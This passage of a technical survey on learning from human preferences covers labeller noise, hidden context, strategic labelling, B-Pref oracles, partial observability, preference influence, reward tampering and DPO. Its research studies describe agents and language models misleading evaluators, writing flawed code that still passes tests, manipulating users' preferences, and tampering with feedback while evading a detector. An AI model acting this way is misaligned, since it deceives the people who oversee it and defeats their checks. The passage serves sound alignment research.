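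Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't reflect any preference. They analysed ratings from 0 to 100 in two existing datasets. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls as 100 and 0, though the researchers considered the requests equivalent. Across all pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Comparisons may be more stable than ratings, so these figures don't measure the error rate of preference labels.

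A more general problem is that people who rated similar requests less consistently also rated them as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a common value, we would not expect removing these people to move the average in one direction.

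One remedy is to add parameters for each labeller and each item to the response model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can describe many patterns of error, but object that it treats having no opinion as having a very noisy one. For example, if the dispatcher has no view on two trips and picks at random, fitting the Bradley-Terry model will give the trips equal returns.

Using a model as the oracle doesn't avoid these problems. Jha tested three language models as judges and found that swapping the order of two answers reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. High agreement is reassuring only if the judges err independently, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

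### When labellers want different things

Suppose the van serves hospitals, which need blood samples quickly, and antique dealers, who need their parcels handled gently. The firm offers an express trip, a padded trip, a standard trip, and a standard trip with a detour. Each group gives half the labels, every pair of trips is compared equally often, and nobody makes a mistake. The program has no record of who gave each label.

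| Trip | Return for a hospital | Return for a dealer | Average return | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Padded | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Standard with detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |

The standard trip wins half its comparisons with the express and padded trips and all its comparisons with the detour. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore ranks it highest, although it arrives too late for the hospitals and is too rough for the dealers. The express trip's average return would be five times as high, and a program given each customer's identity could earn 10 every time.

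Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who gave it or which criterion they used. They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks options by their Borda scores, which explains why the standard trip comes first. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. If most of its users are well off, their labels will train it to give less information about grants for poor students, which helps the majority a little and harms the minority a great deal.

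The method fits a range of possible scores to each option instead of a single score. A wide range can mean that labellers are judging by different standards. In the delivery example, the express and padded trips should have wider ranges than the standard trip. But the program can't determine from these ranges which trip to send to a particular customer.

Poddar and colleagues (2024) address that problem with variational preference learning. A neural network uses a few labels from one person to estimate a short list of numbers describing that person's preferences. The reward model and the policy both take this list as an additional input. Training adjusts the network so that the list helps predict the person's other labels, while a penalty limits unnecessary detail in the list. Here, a single comparison between the express and padded trips would be enough to tell a hospital from a dealer,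 but the method could not tell the groups apart if they agreed on every comparison in the sample.

The method also needs to know which labels came from the same person. Jha points out that some datasets discard this information. HelpSteer2, for example, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

It can be hard to tell whether groups of labellers want different things. Among the MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts and crowd workers preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. Random error alone could produce a similar figure. If all four people had the same reward and each picked the better answer 80% of the time, two unanimous pairs of labellers would contradict each other in about 11% of cases, ignoring ties. Repeated labels from the same people would help to separate differences in reward from error.

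The two groups' labels also produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset. Averaging over thousands of comparisons hid most of the disagreement, though Jha estimates that a ranking of ten chatbots would have an 86% chance of changing. He expects the disagreement to matter more for training a reward model, which learns from individual labels, but did not test this.

Some apparent differences in preference arise because labellers interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding. Fitting a separate reward to each labeller would then be a mistake, and it would be better to clarify the question.

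### Labels intended to change the result

When several people supply labels, each may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two dispatchers label equal numbers of comparisons between A and B and between B and C. For the first, the returns of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, which makes the short cut better. For the second, they are 2, 1.5 and 0, which makes the main road better. If both follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, their combined labels favour A over B 68% of the time and B over C 77% of the time. The fitted gaps are 0.74 and 1.23, which puts B 63% of the way from C to A. The main road is better whenever B is more than 60% of the way, so the van takes it, which the first dispatcher does not want.

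The dispatcher who prefers the short cut can change this by always answering "A" when comparing A with B. The combined frequency rises to 81% and the fitted gap to 1.46. B is now only 46% of the way up, so the van takes the short cut and this dispatcher gains 0.2 per trip. These answers are all true, because the dispatcher does prefer A to B. A dispatcher who was just more careful about that pair would produce the same labels, so nobody could detect the strategy by inspecting them.

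Labellers can manipulate even methods designed to be fair. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for two existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off labeller. In the paper's example, option A is worth 1/2 to both labellers, while option B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both label honestly, MaxMin-RLHF chooses A. But if the first labeller answers as though A were worth only 1/4, the method chooses B, and the first labeller gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

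These results show that people can gain by misreporting, but not that they often do. The closest evidence is work by Treiman and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite. Labellers often changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. They were trying to improve the system, so strategic labels need not be selfish. Even a lone dispatcher might praise a mediocre trip because the van is improving, and the program would then overestimate that trip's return.

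### Scripted oracles

Researchers often replace human labellers with a scripted oracle, such as the synthetic one that Christiano and colleagues used. It calculates labels from a reward hidden from the agent, answers immediately and costs almost nothing. Most scripted oracles always prefer the segment with the higher summed reward.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with less perfect oracles. It includes two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. For each pair of segments, the script works as follows:

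1. If the return of both segments is below a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two returns are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment using the Bradley-Terry model, possibly giving more weight to later steps.
4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

The benchmark starts with an error-free oracle and changes one setting at a time. "Stoc" uses the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, "Mistake" reverses 10% of answers, "Skip" and "Equal" use the first two steps, and "Myopic" gives each time step 10% less weight than the one after it. In a segment of 50 time steps, Myopic gives the last ten about 65% of the total weight, like a labeller who mainly remembers the end of a clip.

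Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and a newer version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both learned fairly efficiently from error-free labels and from the Skip and Equal oracles. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, Skip and Equal worked better than labels that always named a winner. But both algorithms often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc oracles, which give wrong answers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a model less confident in each label, hardly helped.

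The effect of Stoc is hard to interpret because the oracle's error rate at β = 1 depends on the scale of each task's rewards. If two segments differ in return by 0.1, the oracle picks the better one 52% of the time. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises this to 73% without changing the task.

B-Pref also leaves most of the assumptions about the oracle in place:

| Assumption | What B-Pref changes |
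|---|---|
| Summed reward | Later steps can count for more, but the oracle never judges by regret |
| Errors depend only on the gap | Mistake makes errors regardless of the gap |
| Errors are independent | Nothing |
| One judge with a fixed reward | Nothing |
| Sincere answers | Nothing |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any single setting may fail to match human behaviour exactly, and suggest combining settings. That would make the errors more varied, but they would still be independent errors by one sincere judge. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy labels, defines the error-free, Equal and Mistake oracles in the same way. An algorithm that handles random reversals well may still fail if all its labellers misread the question in the same way.

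Success with scripted labels is weak evidence that a method will work with people, because the script and the reward model usually share the same assumption about summed reward, and the test can't show whether that assumption is wrong. Failure with scripted labels doesn't prove that a method will fail with people either, because people sometimes give more useful labels than a script, as they did for the Ant robot in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

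## What if the agent can affect what the oracle sees or wants?

A preference-based MDP places the oracle outside the environment. It assumes that the oracle sees every trajectory in full, judges it by standards the agent can't influence, and gives a label that reaches the program unchanged. A scripted oracle in a simulator can meet all three conditions, but a person who works alongside the agent may meet none of them. When these conditions fail, the resulting mistakes can grow during training, unlike ordinary human error, because reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that gets favourable labels, even if that behaviour makes the labels wrong.

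Suppose a dispatcher who used to prefer the main road now prefers the short cut in 90% of comparisons. The short cut may have improved, the dispatcher may be judging by photographs that don't show breakages, the dispatcher may have got so used to fast deliveries that breakages no longer matter, or the program may be editing the labels. All four explanations fit the same labels, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as opening the boxes, asking a dispatcher who has never worked with the van, or comparing the stored labels with the dispatcher's own notes.

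### What the labeller can't see

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early example from Amodei and colleagues (2017). A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts on video. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

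Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeller who receives only an observation of each trajectory, such as a video or a log. From the observation o, the labeller forms a belief, which gives a probability B(τ | o) to each trajectory τ that might have produced it. The labeller then follows the Bradley-Terry model, with expected returns in place of actual ones:

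P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = σ(β × (G(o₁) − G(o₂))), where G(o) = Σ B(τ | o) × R(τ).

Here G(o) is the apparent return, which is the return the labeller expects the trajectory to have. A program designed on the assumption that the labeller saw everything will fit the apparent return instead of the true one, and then train the policy to maximise the apparent return.

For example, suppose a slow delivery is worth 1.5, so the van should take the main road. The dispatcher sees only the arrival time and a photograph of the closed box, so a parcel that breaks on the short cut looks exactly like a fast, successful delivery. If the dispatcher believes that one such parcel in ten is broken, the short cut appears to have an average return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the van will take it. In fact four in ten break, so the true average return is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A dispatcher who knew the true rate would favour the main road,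 even without opening a box. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally for a labeller who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, though they consider such a labeller unrealistic.

They define two ways in which a policy can go wrong. The overestimation error of a policy is the average amount by which its trajectories look better than they are, counting those that look worse as zero. The underestimation error is the average amount by which they look worse, counted in the same way. Compared with a reference policy, usually the best one, a policy shows

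- deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return
- overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

The van on the short cut shows deceptive inflation, even though it has hidden nothing and only drives a road whose damage doesn't show. A student shows overjustification by spending a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week. Lang and colleagues prove that if ignoring the labeller's limited view leads to a suboptimal policy, that policy must show one or both of these problems compared with an optimal policy whose apparent return is not the highest. Their proof assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observation.

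In one of their examples, the same task can produce either failure. An agent has installed Python on a computer and can now stop or try to install a second package, NumPy. The attempt succeeds half the time. By default, the installer reports only errors, so the log is empty whether the installation succeeds or the agent stops. A "verbose" option makes successes visible but produces a long log that the labeller dislikes. Relative to stopping, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1.

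| Policy | True return | Apparent return, trusting labeller | Apparent return, sceptical labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose option | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting labeller thinks an empty log means a successful installation 90% of the time, so they value an empty log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent learns to stop, which produces an empty log every time without the risk of a visible failure. The sceptical labeller thinks an empty log means success only 10% of the time, and the agent learns to use the verbose option, which reduces its reward by 0.5. Quiet installation is best in both cases, but neither labeller's answers favour it.

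The names fit the definitions only loosely. For example, the agent does not justify anything when it stops in front of the trusting labeller, but stopping there also counts as overjustification because it earns less than quiet installation and removes that policy's small underestimation error of 0.25.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) looked for such effects in ordinary training, without rewards designed to invite cheating. The researchers compared people's verdicts on a language model's answers with the correct verdicts, before and after training on human feedback. According to Lang and Forré's summary, the models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' performance at question answering and programming. In the programming task, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all of the evaluators' tests. The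 evaluators in effect observed the programs through these tests, and training improved the results they saw. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

This can happen without a model intending to deceive. The same paper warns that models deliberately built to mislead are a poor test of methods for detecting unintended misleading behavior. Lang and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or omitted something important.

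### When modelling the labeller's beliefs helps

If the program knows what the labeller believes, it can sometimes work backwards from the apparent return to the true one. In the Python example, the trusting labeller's answers show that an empty log is worth 4.5. The program therefore knows that

0.9 × (return of a quiet success) + 0.1 × (return of stopping) = 4.5.

Other logs supply the missing information. An attempt to install NumPy before Python always fails visibly, and the labels show that this is 1 worse than stopping. Because the model assigns rewards to states, a visible failure after Python is installed must also be 1 worse than stopping there. The labels put the value of that failure at −1, so stopping is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, and the agent can now learn to install quietly.

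In another of their examples, the labels don't determine the true return, even with such a calculation. The agent is installing CUDA, a software package, and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without this instruction, and its true return is 11 either way. But if the labeller thinks both are equally likely, a return of 1 without the instruction and 21 with it would produce the same labels. A program that learned these values would suppress the errors, even if it modelled the labeller's beliefs perfectly.

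Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that could result from changing the rewards of states and that average to zero under the labeller's belief for every observation. If the only such change is zero, the labels determine the return up to a constant, and small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the return. If there are others, some return functions that fit all the labels can lead to worse policies than treating the labeller as if they saw everything.

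Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases, using a synthetic labeller whose exact answer probabilities were available to the program. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that modelled the labeller's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case. The experiments show that the mathematics works when someone supplies the labeller's beliefs, but supplying them is the hard part with real people.

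A person is unlikely to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the labeller thinks each is present. For a parcel that arrived early in a closed box, the dispatcher might put speed at 1 and good condition at 0.9. The apparent return is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The labels can determine the return if the dispatcher's beliefs vary enough across observations. If the dispatcher always believed that speed and good condition went together, the labels couldn't show how much of a parcel's value came from each.

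The program may not need the labeller's exact features. A larger set can work if weighted sums of its features reproduce the labeller's features consistently with the labeller's beliefs, and if those beliefs still vary enough to distinguish the features in the larger set. Lang and Forré suggest building such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model. This would avoid having to list everything a labeller might care about, but the proposal is preliminary, and they leave testing it to future experiments.

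### What the agent can't see

A separate problem is that the agent's own view may be incomplete. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an agent that never observes the true state. The agent has to estimate the state from its history of observations and actions, using a learned model of the environment that may be slightly wrong.

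Suppose the van can't see inside its parcels but can detect a rattle. If 90% of broken parcels and 10% of intact ones rattle, a rattle on the short cut raises the probability of a breakage from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. If the program's model wrongly put the rate for intact parcels at 30%, it would calculate 67%. To explain the dispatcher's dislike of rattling parcels with this lower probability, it would overestimate how much the dispatcher minds a breakage by about 29%. More labels would not correct this, because the error is in the program's model of rattles.

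Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the error in the fitted reward. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows. The rest depends on how accurate the program's beliefs about the state are, and more comparisons do not directly reduce it. At some point, a developer should therefore improve the model of the environment instead of collecting more labels.

They also show when errors in these beliefs stay under control over a long trajectory. Let κ be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and λ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. If

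α = (1 − κ) × (4 − 3λ)

is below 1, the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error introduced at each step. With κ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, for example, α is 0.5 and the factor is 2.

This condition excludes many ordinary problems. A broken parcel stays broken, so if an intact one has a 10% chance of breaking at each step, κ is only 0.1. Then α is below 1 only if λ is above 0.96, so broken and intact parcels must sound almost the same. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

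They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with returns calculated from the beliefs that a perfectly accurate model would form from the agent's own history. The labeller therefore draws the best possible conclusions from what the agent observed. This excludes a dispatcher who sees less than the van, and one who opens the box and sees more. Deceptive inflation can't arise from the labeller's ignorance in this setting, so the result complements the work of Lang and colleagues but doesn't solve the problem they describe.

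### When the agent changes what the labeller wants

The agent can change how a labeller judges what they see, even if they see everything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which extends the MDP with a set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one to another.

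In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first, Bob never wants to see them, but once they have influenced him, he always wants to. By Bob's standards at the time, the first exposure has a reward of −100 and each later one has a reward of 100. If the system maximises the sum of these rewards over more than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

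"Maximise the reward" now has several meanings, depending on which of Bob's standards is applied at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities. To see how they differ, suppose a careful dispatcher values a trip on the main road at 1 and a trip on the short cut at 0. One trip on the short cut makes the dispatcher impatient, and an impatient dispatcher values the short cut at 3 and the main road at 0. A trip on the main road makes the dispatcher careful again. The van makes ten trips, and always taking the main road counts as doing nothing.

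| Objective | Standards applied to each trip | Best route, careful at first | Best route, impatient at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the dispatcher has at the time | Short cut | Short cut |
| Final reward | Those the dispatcher has after the last trip | Short cut | Short cut |
| Initial reward | Those the dispatcher had before the first trip | Main road | Short cut |
| Natural shifts | Those the dispatcher would have had if the van did nothing | Main road | Short cut once, then main road |
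| Constrained real-time reward | Those at the time, which must develop as if the van did nothing | Main road | Main road |
| Myopic reward | Those at the time, looking only one trip ahead | Main road | Short cut |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Both, and neither may rate the policy below doing nothing | Main road | Main road |

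With real-time reward and a careful dispatcher, for example, ten trips on the short cut earn 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, while ten on the main road earn 10. The dispatcher's approval of the nine later trips far outweighs the complaint about the first.

Adding the dispatcher's attitude to the state lets the agent predict the dispatcher's reaction, but someone still has to decide whether the careful or the impatient reaction should count. In the wardrobe example, a larger state that recorded how the first box arrived was enough to remove the choice. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics may not settle which reaction should count. If the dispatcher's original fear of the short cut was unfounded, the same numbers would describe a van that had corrected a mistake, and many people would approve of its influence.

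Using the person's initial standards can lock in whatever they happened to want at the start, as it does with the impatient dispatcher. It can also encourage the agent to influence the person, even though it seems a safe way to prevent manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. By his initial standards, an assistant should push him into that life and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

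Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only if every possible version of the person would rate the resulting policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one that cannot be replaced by another that some versions rate higher and none rate lower. This is an attractive rule for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to change people for the better. But when the versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes, as happens with Bob and with the dispatcher.

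Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help either. A van that plans one trip ahead has no reason to influence the careful dispatcher, but one that plans two ahead does, since 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, influence is always optimal over a long enough period if the influenced person's average reward is higher than any the agent could earn without influence. But clickbait earns immediate clicks and makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

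Learning from comparisons comes closest to the final-reward objective, because people usually judge a trajectory after it has ended. An agent could then gain by changing the labeller's mind before the trajectory ends. The risk seems small when the labeller is a contractor watching two-second clips of a robot, since such short clips leave little room for persuasion. It seems larger when the labeller is a dispatcher who works with the same van for months.

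### When labels change on the way to the agent

In the remaining case, the oracle gives the right label but the agent receives a different one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) models this as a corrupt-feedback MDP. At each step, the agent sends a query and the user answers, but a corruption function may change the answer before the agent receives it. The change can depend on the state, and therefore on what the agent has just done.

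They credit Everitt and colleagues (2017) with proving that learning is impossible if the corruption can take any form. For instance, if the corruption replaces every answer with the same number, the agent learns nothing about what the user wants. Any guarantee therefore has to assume limits on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, decoupled feedback, in which the agent gets answers about states other than the one it is in.

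Uesato and colleagues apply this idea to approval, a numerical rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Ordinarily, the agent receives approval for the action it takes. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks about the other, then uses the answer to update its policy only for the action it asked about.

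Suppose the van's program can deliver a parcel, with an approval of 1, or break into the file of labels, with an approval of 0. Breaking in adds 10 to whatever answer arrives next. An ordinary agent receives 1 for delivering and 10 for breaking in, so it learns to break in. A decoupled agent starts by choosing each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just broken in, which adds 5 to the answer on average. The average answer is therefore 6 for delivering and 5 for breaking in. Delivering still receives 1 more than breaking in, as it would without tampering, so the agent learns to deliver.

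The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to the answer whatever the query. If breaking in added 10 only to answers about breaking in, the decoupled agent would average 5 for answers about breaking in and 1 for answers about delivering, so it would learn to break in. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption don't meet this condition.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback it observes by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

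| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

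Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while a policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent did no worse. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval. An agent that considers only the approval for its next action has no reason to look for the blocks, although it may still throw one it happens to pass. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

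The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that was not trained against it. But when the researchers used it to penalise an agent during training, that agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents did well even though the source of their approval did not check for tampering.

That source was a neural network trained on the true rewards, not a person, and the results average only two runs. A person giving approval would need as much foresight as one comparing single actions.

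Decoupled approval also doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, because tampering can't add 10 to an answer such as "A"; it can only reverse or replace it. If the program chose its queries independently of the van's actions and showed the two options in random order, replacing some labels with "left" would only shrink the fitted gaps without changing their order, as with the distracted dispatcher. Tampering that favoured particular trips would still distort the order.

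Decoupling also doesn't protect against every change in the labeller's standards. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that makes its user inclined to give higher ratings. If all ratings rise equally, decoupling still works. But when the dispatcher becomes impatient, approval for the short cut rises from 0 to 3 while approval for the main road falls from 1 to 0. The change depends on which route the dispatcher is asked to rate, so a decoupled agent that has made the dispatcher impatient will learn to prefer the short cut.

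## Does the training of language models fit this formalism?

When developers fine-tune a language model on preferences, the model is the agent. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the delivery firm trains a chatbot, and a labeller picks the better of two replies to "Where is my parcel?" Researchers fit this situation to the formalism in two ways.

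| Part of the formalism | MDP over tokens | Bandit over replies |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The whole reply |
| Transition | The token joins the end of the text | None |
| Trajectory | The prompt and the reply, token by token | One prompt and one reply |
| Label | Which of two replies to a prompt is better | The same |

### Tokens or whole replies

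*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token version. Each episode starts with a prompt and ends when the model produces an end-of-reply token. Transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The return of a reply is the sum of its token rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to these sums.

In the other version, the model faces a contextual bandit problem, where the agent sees some information, here the prompt, before it chooses. Kaufmann and colleagues see the lack of dynamics to explore as its main appeal. The drawback is that a reply of several hundred tokens gets only one reward.

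Developers often combine two ways of treating a reply: as a single action, and as a sequence of actions, one per token. The reward model scores the whole reply, and the program adds this score at the last token. But proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, estimates a value for every unfinished reply and adjusts the probability of each token separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts PPO with methods such as GRPO, which usually treat the reply as a single action.

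Mixing them causes less trouble than it might seem to, because the state contains the entire text. A token's reward can therefore depend on everything before it, and any score for a reply can be written as a sum of token rewards, so the wardrobe problem, in which no sum of single-step rewards fitted the ranking, can't arise. However, labels for complete replies leave potential shaping undetermined, so we can't tell from them which tokens made a reply better. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewards at the token level, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to divide a reply's score among its tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token influenced the score. This may speed up learning, but we can't use the labels to confirm that the division is right.

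Deterministic transitions also make the labels more useful. Choosing the van's route required the sizes of the returns, not just their order, because the short cut was a gamble. A chatbot can give the best reply with certainty, so a ranking of the replies to a prompt is enough to identify the best one.

### Tools and conversations

Transitions become random again when the model searches the web or waits for a customer's answer, because the search results and the answer become part of the text but the model doesn't choose them. The text also no longer fully describes the situation, since it leaves out the rest of the web and whatever the customer hasn't mentioned.

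*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) covers an intermediate case, in which the first state is random and every later transition is deterministic but possibly unknown to the agent. A language model that uses a calculator fits this description, since the same input always gives the same result. A chatbot talking to a customer doesn't fit, because the customer might answer the same message in several ways. If the chatbot has to choose between a risky message and a safe one, it faces the same problem as the van.

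The transitions may also change after training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI recommends training its most advanced models without live internet access, for safety. A model that learns to search this way may get different results on the real web.

Longer tasks also make it harder to judge a trajectory by its final reply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. A labeller who compared only final replies could prefer one that the model reached through an unwanted action.

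### A fixed set of labels and a penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. This model writes pairs of replies, people label them, and a program fits a reward model to the labels.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the fitted reward.

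People give all their labels in the second step, whereas in the learning loop described earlier they keep giving labels as the policy changes. The chatbot can still write new replies during training, but only the reward model scores them. Developers may also reuse a public dataset whose replies came from another model. The labels then provide little information about the kind of reply the chatbot will give by the end of training.

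Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. For a prompt x and a reply y, the objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the fitted reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually write β for λ, but β already stands for the oracle's reliability here.) KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the replies that the policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it has learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

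The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a precise arrival time 10% of the time and a vague reply otherwise, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the precise reply 23% of the time. With λ = 0.5 it does so 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time.

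The penalty therefore changes which policy is best, even when the reward is exactly right. It also makes the scale of the rewards matter again, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. The toll on the short cut was similar, since the program could weigh it correctly only if it knew the scale of the returns.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the labels in one step, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π\* and solve it for the reward:

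r(x, y) = λ log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

They then substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, which leaves

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(λ log(π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − λ log(π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

The policy is now the only unknown. The program replaces π\* with the model it is training and adjusts the model to make the stored labels as probable as possible. In the chatbot example with λ = 1, the probability of the precise reply rises from 10% to 23% and that of the vague one falls from 90% to 77%. The two logarithms differ by 1, so the formula predicts that labellers prefer the precise reply 73% of the time, which matches a reward gap of 1.

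DPO thus removes the reward model but still assumes that labellers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Where that assumption fails, cyclic preferences, inattention and hidden context can cause errors in DPO much as they do in a reward model.

DPO has a further weakness when every label for a pair is for the same reply, as is always true when the pair has only one label. The fitted gap then grows without limit, as it does in a reward model, and DPO pushes the losing reply's probability towards zero whatever the value of λ. With a separate reward model, the program can limit the gap before it trains the policy.

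Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of the text better than PPO did, and matched or improved on PPO's quality in summaries and single-turn dialogue. Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The changes are larger when the current policy implies the wrong order for the two replies. A version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

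In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO for the MDP over tokens. The logarithm for a reply is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so DPO also assigns an implied reward to each token. This implied reward equals the true reward after potential shaping.

The derivation assumes deterministic transitions. Suppose we used DPO for the van and compared two trips on the short cut, one fast and one that broke the parcel. Both involve the same action, so their logarithms are equal. The formula therefore predicts that the dispatcher prefers the fast trip 50% of the time, whatever the policy, but with β = 1 the dispatcher prefers it 88% of the time. The same problem arises when a chatbot sends a customer the same message twice and gets two different answers, because the formula doesn't account for chance in what follows an action.

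### Nash learning from human feedback

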